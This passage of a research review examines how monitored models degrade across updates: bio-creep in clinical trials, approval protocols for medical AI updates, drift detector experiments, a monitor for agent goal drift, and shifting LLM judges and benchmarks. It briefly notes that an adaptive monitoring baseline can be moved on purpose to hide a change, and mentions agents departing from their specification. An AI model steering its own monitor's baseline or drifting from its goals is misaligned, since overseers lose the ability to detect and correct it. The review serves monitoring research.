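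These figures show what the margins would permit, not that medicine has become less effective. Gladstone and Vach cite two studies of actual trials, one of them their own, and both found that new treatments were on average about as good as their comparators. That supports the more optimistic assumption, under which approvals would on balance improve care. But an average over all of medicine could hide a decline in one line of treatments.

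Coronary stents could plausibly decline in this way. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found many trials in which a new stent or heart valve had no clear other benefit to make up for lost efficacy. These trials often set relative margins above 1.5. Under a margin of 1.5, a complication rate of 4% could become 6% in one generation and 9% in the next. The review warns of bio-creep if manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one, but doesn't report that complication rates have risen.

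Researchers have proposed ways to stop small losses from adding up. *A victim of its own progress*, on migraine prevention, recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo trials. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* considers what happens when researchers shorten a course of treatment step by step, using each accepted length as the next comparator. It proposes testing all the lengths in one trial, so that the shortest course is compared directly with the longest.

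### Updates to medical AI as a series of tests

Feng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to medical software. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers deploy certain updates under a plan agreed in advance, without a new review each time. Feng and colleagues study rules that could decide on such updates automatically, which they call *automatic algorithmic change protocols* (aACPs).

At each time step, the developer proposes a new model, and new patient records with correct answers arrive. The protocol tests all waiting candidates on these records and approves the latest one that passes. A candidate that does not pass within a set time expires. The developer may propose any model, including a worse one, and may use past results to decide what to propose next.

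This is *online hypothesis testing*, in which hypotheses arrive one at a time, their total number is unknown, and the protocol must test each one without waiting for the rest. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is *not* an acceptable update, so a false rejection means approving an unacceptable one.

Feng and colleagues represent acceptable updates as a graph in which each model is a point. An arrow runs from one model to another if the second meets their acceptance criterion, which requires it to be better than the first on at least one measure and worse by no more than a margin $\epsilon$ on any other.

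Arrows from A to B and from B to C don't guarantee an arrow from A to C. Suppose a classifier has 80% sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and 80% specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), with a margin of $\epsilon = 5$ points on each. One update lowers sensitivity to 77.5% and raises specificity to 81.25%. The next raises sensitivity to 78.75% and lowers specificity to 78.75%. Both updates are acceptable, but the final model is worse than the original on both measures. Requiring each update to improve at least one measure slows the decline but doesn't stop it. After $K$ updates, each measure can have fallen by almost $K\epsilon/2$, which is almost 25 points after ten updates in this example.

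The aACP-Reset policy compares each update only with the current model, so it would allow the whole sequence. The aACP-Baseline policy would reject the second update, but it wouldn't protect any gains made since the first approval.

Both protocols also have an error rate that applies to each test separately. If each unacceptable candidate has a 5% chance of being approved, a developer who proposes 20 of them has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Under aACP-Reset, a wrongly approved candidate also becomes the comparator for the next one.

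### Creep from margins and creep from chance

Some creep would occur even if every measurement were perfect, because the margin allows a slightly worse version to pass and become the new reference. Developers can prevent this by using a smaller margin or by comparing new versions with older ones. Collecting more data doesn't help, because a larger sample narrows the confidence interval and so makes a small permitted loss more likely to pass.

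Creep can also come from sampling error, even with a margin of zero, when a worse model is approved because it scores well on the test data by chance. Larger samples and a stricter error rate both reduce this risk, and developers who make many proposals need them more than those who make few. In the drug simulations with constant effects, sampling error seems to have caused most of the harm, since the harm nearly disappeared when the trials were larger.

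### Limiting the number of bad approvals

Feng and colleagues define a *bad approval* as the approval of a model that is unacceptable relative to *any* previously approved model, including the first. Their *Bad Approval Count* is the expected number of these in a recent window of $W$ time steps:

$$\mathrm{BAC}_W(T) = E\left[\sum_{t=\max(1,\,T-W)}^{T} b_t\right]$$

where $b_t$ is 1 if the protocol makes a bad approval at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. A protocol called aACP-BAC keeps this number below a chosen level at all times, provided that the population doesn't change.

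It tests each candidate against all previously approved models, which addresses the creep caused by the margin. If the tests made no mistakes, neither sensitivity nor specificity could fall more than $\epsilon$ below the highest level that any approved model had reached.

Comparing a candidate with many models would normally mean dividing the permitted error rate, $\alpha$, among the comparisons. *Gate-keeping* avoids this by making the comparisons in a fixed order, from the oldest model to the newest, and stopping at the first failure. To approve an unacceptable candidate, the protocol must wrongly pass it at the first comparison it should fail. The chance of that mistake is at most $\alpha$, so every comparison can use the full $\alpha$. If the protocol approves another model while a candidate is waiting, the candidate must also pass a comparison with that model.

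Each comparison is also a *group-sequential* test, which allows several checks of the results as data arrive. A rule fixed in advance divides the permitted error among these checks. Without this rule, repeated checking would raise the false-approval rate, for the same reason it raises false alarms in a drift monitor.

The remaining part, *alpha-investing*, limits errors across candidates. The protocol assigns each new candidate an error rate from a fixed budget, 0.2 in the simulations, and returns that amount to the budget when the candidate's tests leave the window. The error rates in the window therefore never add up to more than 0.2, and the expected number of bad approvals in the window can't exceed their sum. If a developer proposes a model at every step and the window covers 15 steps, each candidate gets an error rate of roughly 0.013 instead of 0.05, so it needs stronger evidence to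 pass.

Feng and colleagues also consider a looser standard for developers whose models improve on average. A *benchmark* is an approved model that the protocol has found superior to the previous benchmark, with no margin for loss. The first of their *Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios* is

$$\frac{E[\text{bad approvals in the window}]}{E[1 + \text{new benchmarks in the window}]}$$

and the second replaces bad approvals with bad benchmarks, those that aren't truly superior. A protocol called aACP-BABR limits both. Each new benchmark increases the testing budget, so a developer who delivers real improvements gets faster approvals. Dividing by the number of approvals would be easier to exploit. With a margin of 5 points, a developer could alternate for ever between a model at 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity and another at 78% and 82%, and collect an approval every time.

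### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues compared these four protocols with the two extremes of never updating and approving everything. They ran each simulation 50 times with a margin of 5 points on both measures. The table gives sensitivity; specificity was similar in most cases.

| Simulation | Never update | Baseline | Reset | BAC | BABR | Approve all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
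| Steady decline, final | 78.8% | 77.9% | 71.5% | 77.8% | 77.7% | not reported |
| Rise and fall, final | 69.7% | 74.9% | 80.1% | 79.9% | 79.9% | 71.1% |
| Retraining on more data, average | 57.4% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 92.2% |
| Large improvements, average | 68.2% | 77.9% | 77.1% | 75.3% | 75.7% | 79.0% |

In the first simulation, which ran for 200 steps, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Reset made about nine updates and lost roughly 7 points on both measures. This was much less than the 22 points that nine updates could permit, but the final model still missed 73 more sick patients in every 1,000 than the original. Baseline did well because the first model was also the best in this simulation.

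The second simulation reversed their ranking. Models improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Baseline approved 43 models on average, and in the worst window about six of the approvals were bad. It kept approving declining models as long as they were acceptable compared with the poor first version. Reset made almost no bad approvals, presumably because the declining models got worse on both measures at once and so failed its requirement to improve on at least one.

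BAC and BABR made no bad approvals in either simulation. Fifty runs are too few to distinguish zero from a rate of a few percent, but Baseline and Reset each failed at a much higher rate than that in one of the two simulations.

The last two rows show how stricter protocols can delay improvements. In the third simulation, a developer retrained a simple model on accumulating data for 40 steps, and nearly every update was an improvement. All the protocols that allowed updates ended near 95% sensitivity, but the stricter ones took longer to get there. Averaged over the run, BAC's sensitivity was 1.5 points lower than Reset's and almost 10 points lower than it would have been if every update had been approved. Compared with approving everything, BAC would have missed 97 more patients in every 1,000 with the disease. In the fourth simulation, each proposed model was 4 points better than the last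 approved one on both measures. BAC averaged 1.8 points less than Reset, and BABR, which rewards improvement, recovered only 0.4 points of that.

Feng and colleagues describe this as control without a substantial loss of good updates. That seems fair when the comparison is with Reset, but less fair when the developer is reliable and the alternative is to deploy every update at once. However, a regulator doesn't know in advance which developers are reliable.

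The guarantee also covers only one window at a time. Over 200 steps, a limit of 0.2 per 15 steps would allow an average of two or three bad approvals. An infinitely long window would limit the total, but the protocol would use up its budget without ever recovering it and could eventually approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with manufacturers using an automatic protocol in between.

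### When the patient population changes

These results assume that the population and data source stay constant, so that last year's patients are a fair sample for judging a model to be used on next year's. Feng and colleagues also tested cases where this assumption fails. BAC still worked when every model's performance rose and fell together, because the models' ranking stayed the same. When the ranking kept changing, BAC approved models that happened to look good at the time, and sensitivity ended at 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the acceptability graph is fairly stable before using either BAC or BABR.

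Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, replaces the assumption of a constant population with a weaker one. The population may change at every step, even in response to the model, but no change may alter any model's expected loss by more than a known amount. The method, *learning to approve*, also lets the system abstain and pass a case to a doctor. Each abstention counts as a fixed loss $\delta$.

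Instead of committing to one approval rule, the method runs several at once, from approving everything to always abstaining. All start with equal weight. After each batch of data, the method updates the weight of rule $j$ according to the loss $\ell_{t,j}$ of the model that the rule would have deployed:

$$w_{t+1,j} \propto w_{t,j}\, e^{-\lambda \ell_{t,j}}$$

The learning rate $\lambda$ averaged about 1.6 in Feng's simulations. At that rate, the weight of a rule with a loss of 0.1 grows by a factor of 1.38 per step relative to that of a rule with a loss of 0.3, and is about 25 times as large after ten steps. The deployed system combines the models that the rules favour, and the rules' weighted outputs determine how often it abstains.

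With a suitable learning rate, the expected average loss over the whole period never exceeds $\delta + \epsilon$, whatever models the developer proposes. Neither $\delta$ nor $\epsilon$ depends on the last approved model, so approving a worse model doesn't relax the limit. But the limit can be loose. In the simulations, Feng set $\delta$ equal to the first model's loss and $\epsilon$ to 60% of $\delta$, which would allow an average loss 60% higher than the first model's. Because the limit applies to an average, low losses early on can also offset higher losses later.

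The method did considerably better in simulations than its guarantee. Feng tested it in four situations, two with a stable population and two with a changing one. No fixed rule was best in all four, but a version of the method that chose among 12 rules matched or beat the best of the four fixed rules in each.

Feng also ran the method on hospital records from 2009 to 2019, with a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Without updates, the model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Approving every quarterly update without any test gave the lowest average loss, 0.075, and learning to approve averaged about 0.08 as it shifted its weight towards that rule. On Yelp reviews, the model predicted star ratings from text. Without updates after January 2008, its average error grew from 0.85 to 1.15 stars by 2018. Repeated testing worked best on the Yelp data, and learning to approve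 did nearly as well.

So in both datasets, the original system's performance would have declined without updates. Neither dataset is a strong test of the danger from updates, because the simulated developers were honest and retrained on recent data. The hospital had also shifted the dates in its records to protect patients' privacy, which probably hid some of the drift. The method needs a correct answer for every monitored case. It also controls only one measure of performance, so a model could stay within the limit on average while getting worse for a particular group of patients.

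## Experiments with drift detectors and repeatedly updated models

In most real data streams, nobody knows exactly when drift began, so a late alarm is hard to tell from a false one. Researchers therefore often test detectors on artificial streams, where they choose the time and size of each change.

### Detectors on streams with known changes

Hinder and colleagues tested six detectors on artificial streams of 750 observations, usually with one abrupt change at a random point. In one of the three types of change, all the data shifted in the same direction. In the other two, only the relation between two measurements changed, for example from rising together to moving in opposite directions, while each measurement on its own looked the same as before. The researchers normally added three columns of noise, cut each stream into overlapping chunks and ran every setting 500 times.

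They measured the probability that a detector gives a chunk with drift a higher score than a chunk without drift. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. This measure needs no alarm threshold, but it doesn't show what share of changes a monitor in use would catch or how long it would take to raise an alarm.

The detectors generally did better on larger changes. One detector, which tests each measurement separately, did little better than guessing when only the relation between measurements had changed. Adding columns of noise made all the detectors worse, and all of them performed poorly when a stream changed several times.

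The results also depended heavily on where the reference ended. Three of the detectors split each chunk at its midpoint and compare the two halves. If a change comes 50 observations into a chunk of 250, then 75 of the 125 observations in the first half are already new data, and the halves differ by only 40% of the real change. When Hinder and colleagues placed the change exactly at the midpoint, these detectors did much better and their scores varied less. A fourth detector, ShapeDD, uses the same test as one of the three but first looks for a promising place to split. It detected even small changes well on most of the data.

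In another experiment, Hinder and colleagues kept the reference fixed. They trained several models on the first 100 observations and used them to score how unusual the later ones were. Most of these models did well only when the change was fairly strong, so the researchers made the default change four times as large for the remaining comparisons. The models scored observations one at a time instead of comparing two samples. After a moderate shift, most individual observations may still look ordinary even though the sample as a whole has clearly moved. The experiment is therefore better evidence against scoring observations individually than against keeping the first 100 as the reference.

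All of these changes were abrupt. Khan and Sadaoui also tested slower ones, using 15 methods on artificial streams of 40,000 observations. Each stream changed three times, either abruptly or over 1,000 observations. When a detector raised an alarm, the classifier retrained on recent data. The table gives results for classifiers built on a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that learns from one observation at a time. Scores again run from 0.5 for guessing to 1, but here they measure how well the classifier separates the two classes.

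| Method | Abrupt changes | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Five detectors that track errors | 0.58–0.69 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Six detectors that compare windows | 0.60–0.61 | 0.59–0.60 |
| Four ensembles of classifiers | 0.72–0.94 | 0.61–0.94 |

Ensembles combine many classifiers and give less weight to the weak ones or replace them, and the best ensembles scored no lower when the changes were gradual. Average scores with the detectors hide large differences between streams. Classifiers paired with detectors that compare windows of data scored about 0.78 on one family of streams and close to 0.5 on the other two. Either the detectors missed those changes or retraining didn't help, and the scores can't show which. Khan and Sadaoui knew when every change occurred, so they could have reported detection rates and delays, but they give only the classifiers' scores.

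They also ran the methods on two real streams, of electricity prices and network traffic. The first two groups of detectors got almost identical results on these streams, and one detector in each group had the same exceptionally low score of 0.38. It is odd for different methods to match so closely, so the real-data comparison is probably weak evidence.

These transitions are also not very gradual. Each takes 1,000 observations, and the stream then stays the same for more than 9,000. That gives a detector plenty of time to compare the old state with the new one, which it wouldn't have if the change never stopped.

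### The Window Dilemma

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that the drift a detector reports results from how it selects and divides the data, and not necessarily from the process that generates them.

In their example, a measurement has a constant standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises steadily from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. Ideally, a detector would compare the distributions at the start and the end, but in practice it has to divide the 100 steps into an older and a newer part. If it divides them early, the older part represents the start well, but the newer part mixes nearly everything after that. Dividing them late causes the opposite problem. If it divides them in the middle, neither part represents its end of the stream accurately.

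The arithmetic supports part of this argument. Under any steady drift, the means of the two parts differ by half of the true change, wherever the division falls. Here that difference is 5. Each half of an even division has a standard deviation of about 1.75, because it mixes observations with different means. The halves are therefore less than 3 standard deviations apart, while the true start and end are 10 apart.

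But the windows only shrink a difference that exists. If the distribution never changed, no choice of windows would produce a difference, apart from the false alarms that any statistical test can give. Seasonal data come closest to a counterexample, because short windows can show drift where a comparison of whole years would find none. Even then, the seasons do differ, and the two comparisons test for different changes. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that a detector might well detect the change in their example.

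The underestimate comes from taking both samples from one continuous stretch and using every observation in it. If someone had stored the first ten observations and compared them with the last ten, the means would have differed by about 9. A stored original baseline therefore avoids most of the problem, as long as little drift occurred while the team was collecting it.

Comparing samples from particular dates also helps. A monitoring team can check whether this month's applicants differ from those in the month when assessors accepted the system, even if nobody knows when the change happened. The answer depends on the month chosen, and an unusual month makes a poor baseline even if it is carefully preserved. A drift figure is therefore hard to interpret without the dates of both samples.

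Gower-Winter and colleagues also call drift detection "ill-posed", mainly because there is usually no way to check whether an alarm was right. Improved accuracy in a classifier that uses a detector is weak evidence that the detector works, though researchers often rely on it. Each alarm triggers retraining, and frequent retraining can improve accuracy whether or not anything has changed. Gower-Winter and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks in which detectors that raised more alarms tended to do better, up to a point.

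Deciding when drift began is difficult, which complicates the choice between detectors. This difficulty matters less for a test against a fixed limit on loss, which doesn't require that decision.

### A moving threshold for agents

Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, reports some of the most favourable results for an adaptive baseline. Shukla simulated AI agents that modernised software, checked data or drafted credit memos, and then introduced faults, including *goal drift*, in which an agent departs from its specification.

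The adaptive monitor detected goal drift after 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits on each measurement. Its false-positive rate was 0.9%, compared with 4.5% for the fixed limits. When Shukla compared the methods at settings that caught 95% of all faults, the false-positive rates were higher, at 7.5% for the adaptive monitor and 18.6% for the fixed limits.

It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from the moving baseline, because the monitor also combines measurements into five scores, for areas such as safety and economic impact, and looks for unusual combinations of them. Shukla tested a version with moving thresholds but without the check for combinations. It took 9.8 seconds, 2.5 seconds less than fixed limits, but with only ten runs per method, that difference could easily be due to chance. The larger gain came from using moving thresholds and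 the combination check together.

The reported figures are also inconsistent. According to the text, the full monitor was 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster than fixed limits across the types of fault, but the averages imply a difference of 6.7 seconds for goal drift and 7.5 seconds for safety violations.

The design would also have trouble detecting a slow, steady decline. The monitor first standardises each measurement using the mean and standard deviation of its last 80 values. It then combines the standardised values into the five scores and compares each score with an exponentially weighted baseline, in which the newest value has a weight of 0.25.

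Suppose a measurement falls by the same small amount at every step, without random variation. Its distance from the sliding mean levels off, as with any sliding window, so its standardised value stops changing. The weighted baseline then converges to that value. The check for unusual combinations also uses a running average, which eventually catches up too. The monitor might therefore raise an alarm when the decline begins, but if nobody acts, the alarm will stop while the decline continues. A fixed limit would trigger an alarm later, but that alarm would continue.

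Shukla tested gradual drift, and the full monitor detected it 22% sooner than moving thresholds alone. But simulations with delays of a few seconds mainly measure how quickly a monitor detects the onset of a change, not whether it still compares the system with its starting point. An agent that suddenly begins to ignore its instructions needs to be detected quickly, and a moving threshold may do that well.

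A baseline that updates itself can also be moved on purpose by someone who wants to hide a change.

### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Gower-Winter and colleagues compared drift detectors with a fixed schedule to find out whether detectors help beyond causing more frequent retraining. They used 11 real or partly real data streams of 1,600 to 581,012 observations each. Each classifier predicted an observation's label before learning from it. In one group of tests, a detector's alarm reset the classifier, which then started learning from scratch. In another, the classifier reset at regular intervals.

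The table shows each method's median rank for accuracy among the 22 methods in the study, so lower is better. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats each measurement as independent evidence.

| When the classifier resets | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17 | 13 |
| On a schedule | 12 | 13 |
| After an ADWIN alarm | 16 | 12 |
| After a DDM alarm | 14 | 9 |
| After a D3 alarm (logistic version) | 15 | 10 |
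| After a D3 alarm (tree version) | 9 | 9 |
| After an IBDD alarm | 10 | 11 |

ADWIN and DDM monitor the classifier's errors, and the other detectors monitor its inputs. Scheduled resets beat three of the five detectors with naive Bayes but none with Hoeffding trees. Results also varied between streams. On one stream with incremental drift, naive Bayes reached 39% accuracy with scheduled resets, 46% with no resets and 52% with DDM. Resetting every 60 observations seems to have discarded too much useful data there.

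Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that traditional methods often do better than those that detect drift. They base this mostly on random forests, which combine many decision trees and are stronger classifiers than the two in the table. They retrained one forest at intervals on the latest batch of data and another on all the data so far, and compared these traditional forests with two designed for streams, only one of which used drift detectors. When all four were updated at the same intervals, the most accurate on each stream was a traditional forest. The one trained on all the data was best on eight streams, and the one trained on only the latest batch was best on three, including both insect streams, whose creators had built in drift.

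A forest that never retrained was often far less accurate. On one stream it was right 14% of the time, compared with 80% and 81% for the two that retrained. Outdated training can explain only part of that gap, because the unchanging forest had learned from just 100 observations. On a stream of ozone measurements, its accuracy was within a percentage point of the others, and so was the accuracy of a rule that always predicted the most common answer.

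These results concern the data a model should learn from, which may differ from the data a monitor should compare it with. Keeping old observations improved many predictions, and recent data worked well on the insect streams, but neither result shows which baseline a monitor should use. A team could retrain a model every week on fresh data and still test each version against the one that assessors first accepted. Gower-Winter and colleagues ask what a drift detector is for if retraining on a schedule works so well. For a team that has to answer for the system's behaviour, part of the answer is that retraining can keep a model accurate without showing how much it has changed.

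Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, come closer to testing the updating rule itself. They turned five datasets with no time order into streams by applying controlled shifts to groups of similar records, and compared six rules on the same streams. One never retrained the model, one retrained it continually on a sliding window, and one retrained it when ADWIN raised an alarm about the model's overall errors. The other three checked for changes in parts of the data, and the main one ran ADWIN separately within each group of records.

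Sliding-window retraining often gave the best predictions but needed the most computing and the most labeled data. Retraining only after an alarm on the overall data required fewer updates, and accuracy remained competitive. Monitoring each group separately cut the retraining effort by up to 75%, also with competitive accuracy.

Local monitoring can reveal losses of accuracy that barely affect the average. If the error rate doubles from 8% to 16% for a tenth of a lender's customers, the overall rate rises by only 0.8 points, too little to cross a one-point threshold. When developers retrain a whole model because of a problem in one group, they may also change its behaviour towards customers whose data haven't changed. Cabrera Martin and colleagues give this as one reason for updating only where there is evidence of drift.

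### Distance from the first version

A forest that retrains every 500 observations goes through more than 100 versions on the longer of the two insect streams. Gower-Winter and colleagues report its average accuracy over the whole stream, which can't show whether the last version lost an ability the first one had. Cabrera Martin and colleagues likewise judge their rules mainly by predictive performance and cost. An updating rule could do well on both while the model moved steadily away from its original behaviour on some kinds of cases.

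The question is more pressing for language-model agents because they can change without being retrained. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent with memory is not the same test object from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. They list re-baselining and monitoring for goal drift among the tasks that move into deployment. Their evidence is a review of 240 testing practices, not an experiment measuring how much such agents change.

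None of the experiments above repeatedly updated a language model, or let an agent modify itself, and then compared each version with both its predecessor and the first version, so they can't show whether small losses in such systems accumulate, level off or reverse. Feng and colleagues did simulate approval policies with different comparison rules, but they used simple diagnostic models and invented sequences of updates.

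An experiment on this question would need two measurements that Gower-Winter and colleagues mention when discussing drift. *Path length* is the total change along the way, and *magnitude* is the distance between two points in time, such as the start and the end. Comparing each model with its predecessor gives only the path length.

Comparing the change per update with the total distance from the starting point would also give some evidence about the cause. Suppose each of 25 updates moves a system by one unit. If they all push in the same direction, the system ends 25 units from its starting point. If the directions are random and independent, the typical distance is the square root of 25, or 5 units. If something pulls the system back towards its original behaviour, the distance stops growing.

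To test re-baselining itself, the researchers would have to give several copies of a system the same candidate updates and replace the baseline at a different interval for each copy. Otherwise, a difference between two copies might come from the updates rather than the interval. They would also need to keep the test cases and scoring fixed.

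## Measurement studies: when the tests, judges and scoring rules change

Keeping the test cases and scoring fixed is harder than it sounds. Suppose a company requires its chatbot to have at least 85% of its answers accepted by a language model acting as *judge*, and 90% of the answers are acceptable. A judge that flags 80% of the bad answers and 15% of the good ones will accept 78.5% of all answers, so the chatbot fails. If the provider then replaces the judge with one that flags only 60% of the bad answers and 5% of the good ones, the acceptance rate rises to 89.5% and the same chatbot passes.

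Changes to test conditions can have the same effect. Version 0.4 of *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks for business software, raised the time limit for each attempt from 30 to 60 minutes. An agent that needs 45 minutes for a task can finish it only under the new limit. The benchmark has version numbers because even minor changes in implementation can alter the results.

### Anchor items

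Yitao Li's method in *Who Drifted* separates a decline in the system from a change in the judge by using *anchor items*, stored outputs that never change:

1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside some outputs that people have already scored, and freezes both the outputs and the human scores.
2. The judge scores every anchor once. The average difference between its scores and the human ones is the *baseline gap*. This needn't be zero, since a judge may always have been a little generous.
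3. During monitoring, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as after every fifth live item.
4. A running test compares the new gaps with the baseline gap and raises an alarm if they differ by too much.
5. A rule combines this alarm with the main monitor's alarm about live outputs. If the anchor alarm comes first, or follows the main alarm within a set number of items (the *guard window*), the verdict is "judge". If the main alarm sounds without an anchor alarm in that time, the verdict is "system".

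The test in step 4 uses bets, as WATCH does. If the judge gives an anchor the score $y$ and people gave it $h$, both between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is $g = (y - h + 1)/2$. Each rescoring multiplies the stake, initially 1, by

$$1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)$$

where $q_0$ is the baseline average of $g$ and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. This stake grows if the judge has become harsher, and a second stake, with the sign reversed, grows if it has become more lenient. With five qualities to score there are ten stakes. Raising an alarm when any of them reaches 100 keeps the chance of ever giving a false alarm at or below 10%.

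A change in the system can't affect the anchors because they are stored answers that the system never regenerates. If a bad release ruins the chatbot's live answers, the anchors and their human scores stay the same, so only a change in the judge can change the gap between its scores and the human ones. A steady gap therefore doesn't show whether the system is still working well.

Li tested the method on 1,498 responses from AI assistants and 1,498 summaries, all with human ratings. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items with a change at item 300, and Li ran each condition 60 times. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which changed average scores by −0.01 to +0.07. With 200 anchors and rescoring every five items, the method identified the change of judge in all 60 runs on the responses and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 anchors and rescoring every 20 items,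 it did so in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

Detection was slow, taking a median of about 500 items on the responses. Two of the 60 alarms there probably came before the change, since another table gives a detection rate of 97%. The method never attributed the change to the system when only the judge had changed, but this was an easy test because the main monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge was mostly more lenient.

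A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the live scores. With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly identified the system as the cause in 29 of 120 runs on the responses and 5 of 120 on the summaries. Extending the window to 300 items cut these errors to 10 and 0. In half of these runs the system had also got worse, and Li's rule counts "judge" as the right verdict there, because nobody can trust the main alarm until the judge works properly again. The team would still have to find the system's decline afterwards.

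With too few anchors, a monitor can mistake a change in the judge for a change in the system, which can be worse than missing an alarm. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores by 0.25, the smaller set-up attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs on the responses and 58 of 60 on the summaries. The main monitor had reached its threshold long before the anchors reached theirs. A team that trusted the verdict would have rolled back a healthy product. The larger set-up made this mistake in none of the runs on the responses and 5 on the summaries. It cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every live item.

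Li also tried what he describes as the usual practice, which is to rerun a significance test on a rolling window of gaps after each new observation. This raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged streams of responses, compared with about 3% for the anchor method.

The anchor test uses only average gaps, so it can miss a judge that becomes stricter on some answers and more lenient on others. It can also miss a change that affects only a kind of output the system didn't produce when the team chose the anchors. The human scores can also go out of date. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time but leaves open how to do it. Relabelling resets the baseline gap, so if the judge changes unnoticed just beforehand, the change becomes part of the new baseline.

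### When graders revise the criteria

Human graders often change their criteria as they work. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Stephanie Jarmak recommends that experts label the same sample separately, study their disagreements, rewrite the definitions and try again on fresh items. She cites work by Cemri and colleagues in which six annotators repeated this process until they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement after correcting for the amount expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

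Revising a definition when graders disagree is good practice before monitoring begins, because disagreements show where the definition is vague. After monitoring begins, a revised definition changes the acceptance criterion. If graders decide in June that an answer without a source is a failure, the pass rate may fall even though the system and the required percentage are the same as in May. Graders' standards may also shift without any decision, as they get used to the outputs they see every day.

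Jarmak advises storing each grader's original label, the agreed label and the version of the scoring guide. If a team also keeps the old outputs, it can regrade a sample of them under the new guide to measure how much the new guide alone changed the pass rate.

### Rerunning the old version

A team that keeps only the old version's score can't separate a worse candidate from a changed test environment. Let $O_1$ be the old version's stored score, $O_2$ its score when rerun today and $N_2$ the candidate's score today. Then

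$$N_2 - O_1 = (N_2 - O_2) + (O_2 - O_1)$$

Suppose the old version scored 80% last year and the candidate scores 74% today. If the old version now scores 75%, changes in the environment account for five of the six lost points. This is why Jarmak wants the old version kept in working order. Stored images of test environments disappear, software dependencies change and outside tools start to behave differently, so she recommends rerunning at least a sample of the old tests.

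Faults in the test environment can be large. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one experimental condition's edits leaked into another's evaluation through shared storage. Also, when a model server wasn't ready, the software treated its errors as permanent skips, which removed about 20% of the episodes in the affected batches. The researchers fixed both faults before the analysis, but a less careful team's stored scores might be affected by either.

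Keeping the old code isn't always enough to reproduce a test. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) regrades the stored work of DGM, a coding agent that modifies itself and uses test results to decide which versions to promote. The archive holds 6,006 evaluations of 245 versions. The study treats a test as unstable if repeated gradings of the same work disagree, and counts a result as drift from the original environment if most gradings agree with each other but differ from the archived verdict. The researchers first had to account for DGM deleting an agent's changes to test files before grading, and for newer environment images handling some set-up edits differently from the archived runs.

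One rerun is seldom enough either. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an experiment that ran six agent configurations ten times each on the same bug-fixing tasks. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, with standard deviations above 1.5 points. In the paper's own experiments on predicting late flights, a planned upgrade to a larger model changed the results by about as much as the noise in a single run.

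Some of this noise comes from the models themselves. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts to GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. On average, 20 to 30 runs produced roughly five to seven distinct answers, or 24% of the number of runs. Many may have differed only in wording, which Nicholson's measures can't distinguish from a change in meaning.

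Jarmak suggests at least three runs of each version. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1.2 points. In the example above, three runs of each would be enough to confirm the five-point change in the environment, but not the one-point difference between the versions.

### Reusing or replacing the test data

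Developers who reuse a test set gradually fit their system to it. Suppose they score 100 versions that are all 92% accurate on the same 1,000 cases and keep the one with the highest score. If the versions' errors are independent, that version will score about 94% on average without being any better than the rest. Jarmak points out that this happens even if the developers never retrain the model, because they choose its prompts and tools by test score.

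The answers to public tests can also end up in training data. Jarmak reports that when OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of bug-fixing tasks, leading models reproduced details of the solutions when given only a task identifier. The effect on scores varies. She also cites a study that rebuilt a public arithmetic test with new problems. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new version, but many of the most advanced models showed little drop.

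Replacing the cases solves these problems but makes it harder to compare results over time. For example, a team might test each model only on tasks published after that model's training data ends. If this year's model scores three points lower than last year's, the model may be worse or the tasks may be harder. Jarmak recommends using the old and new sets side by side for a while, reporting results on the cases they share and setting a new baseline for the revised set.

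*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse one test set many times. The developers never see the test data, but a program answers their questions about it. For each version of a model, the program compares the score on the developers' own data with the score on the test data. If the two are close, it returns the score on the developers' data, which reveals very little about the test data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score. The program adds random noise to both the threshold and any test score it returns. Developers can therefore safely ask far more questions than if they saw every test score.

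The protection eventually runs out, because each answer that draws on the hidden data uses up part of a fixed budget. It also doesn't help with a test that is already public or no longer resembles the system's real work. The added noise can hide small losses, such as the 0.4 points per update that took a classifier from 92% to 88%.

### METR's change of test suite

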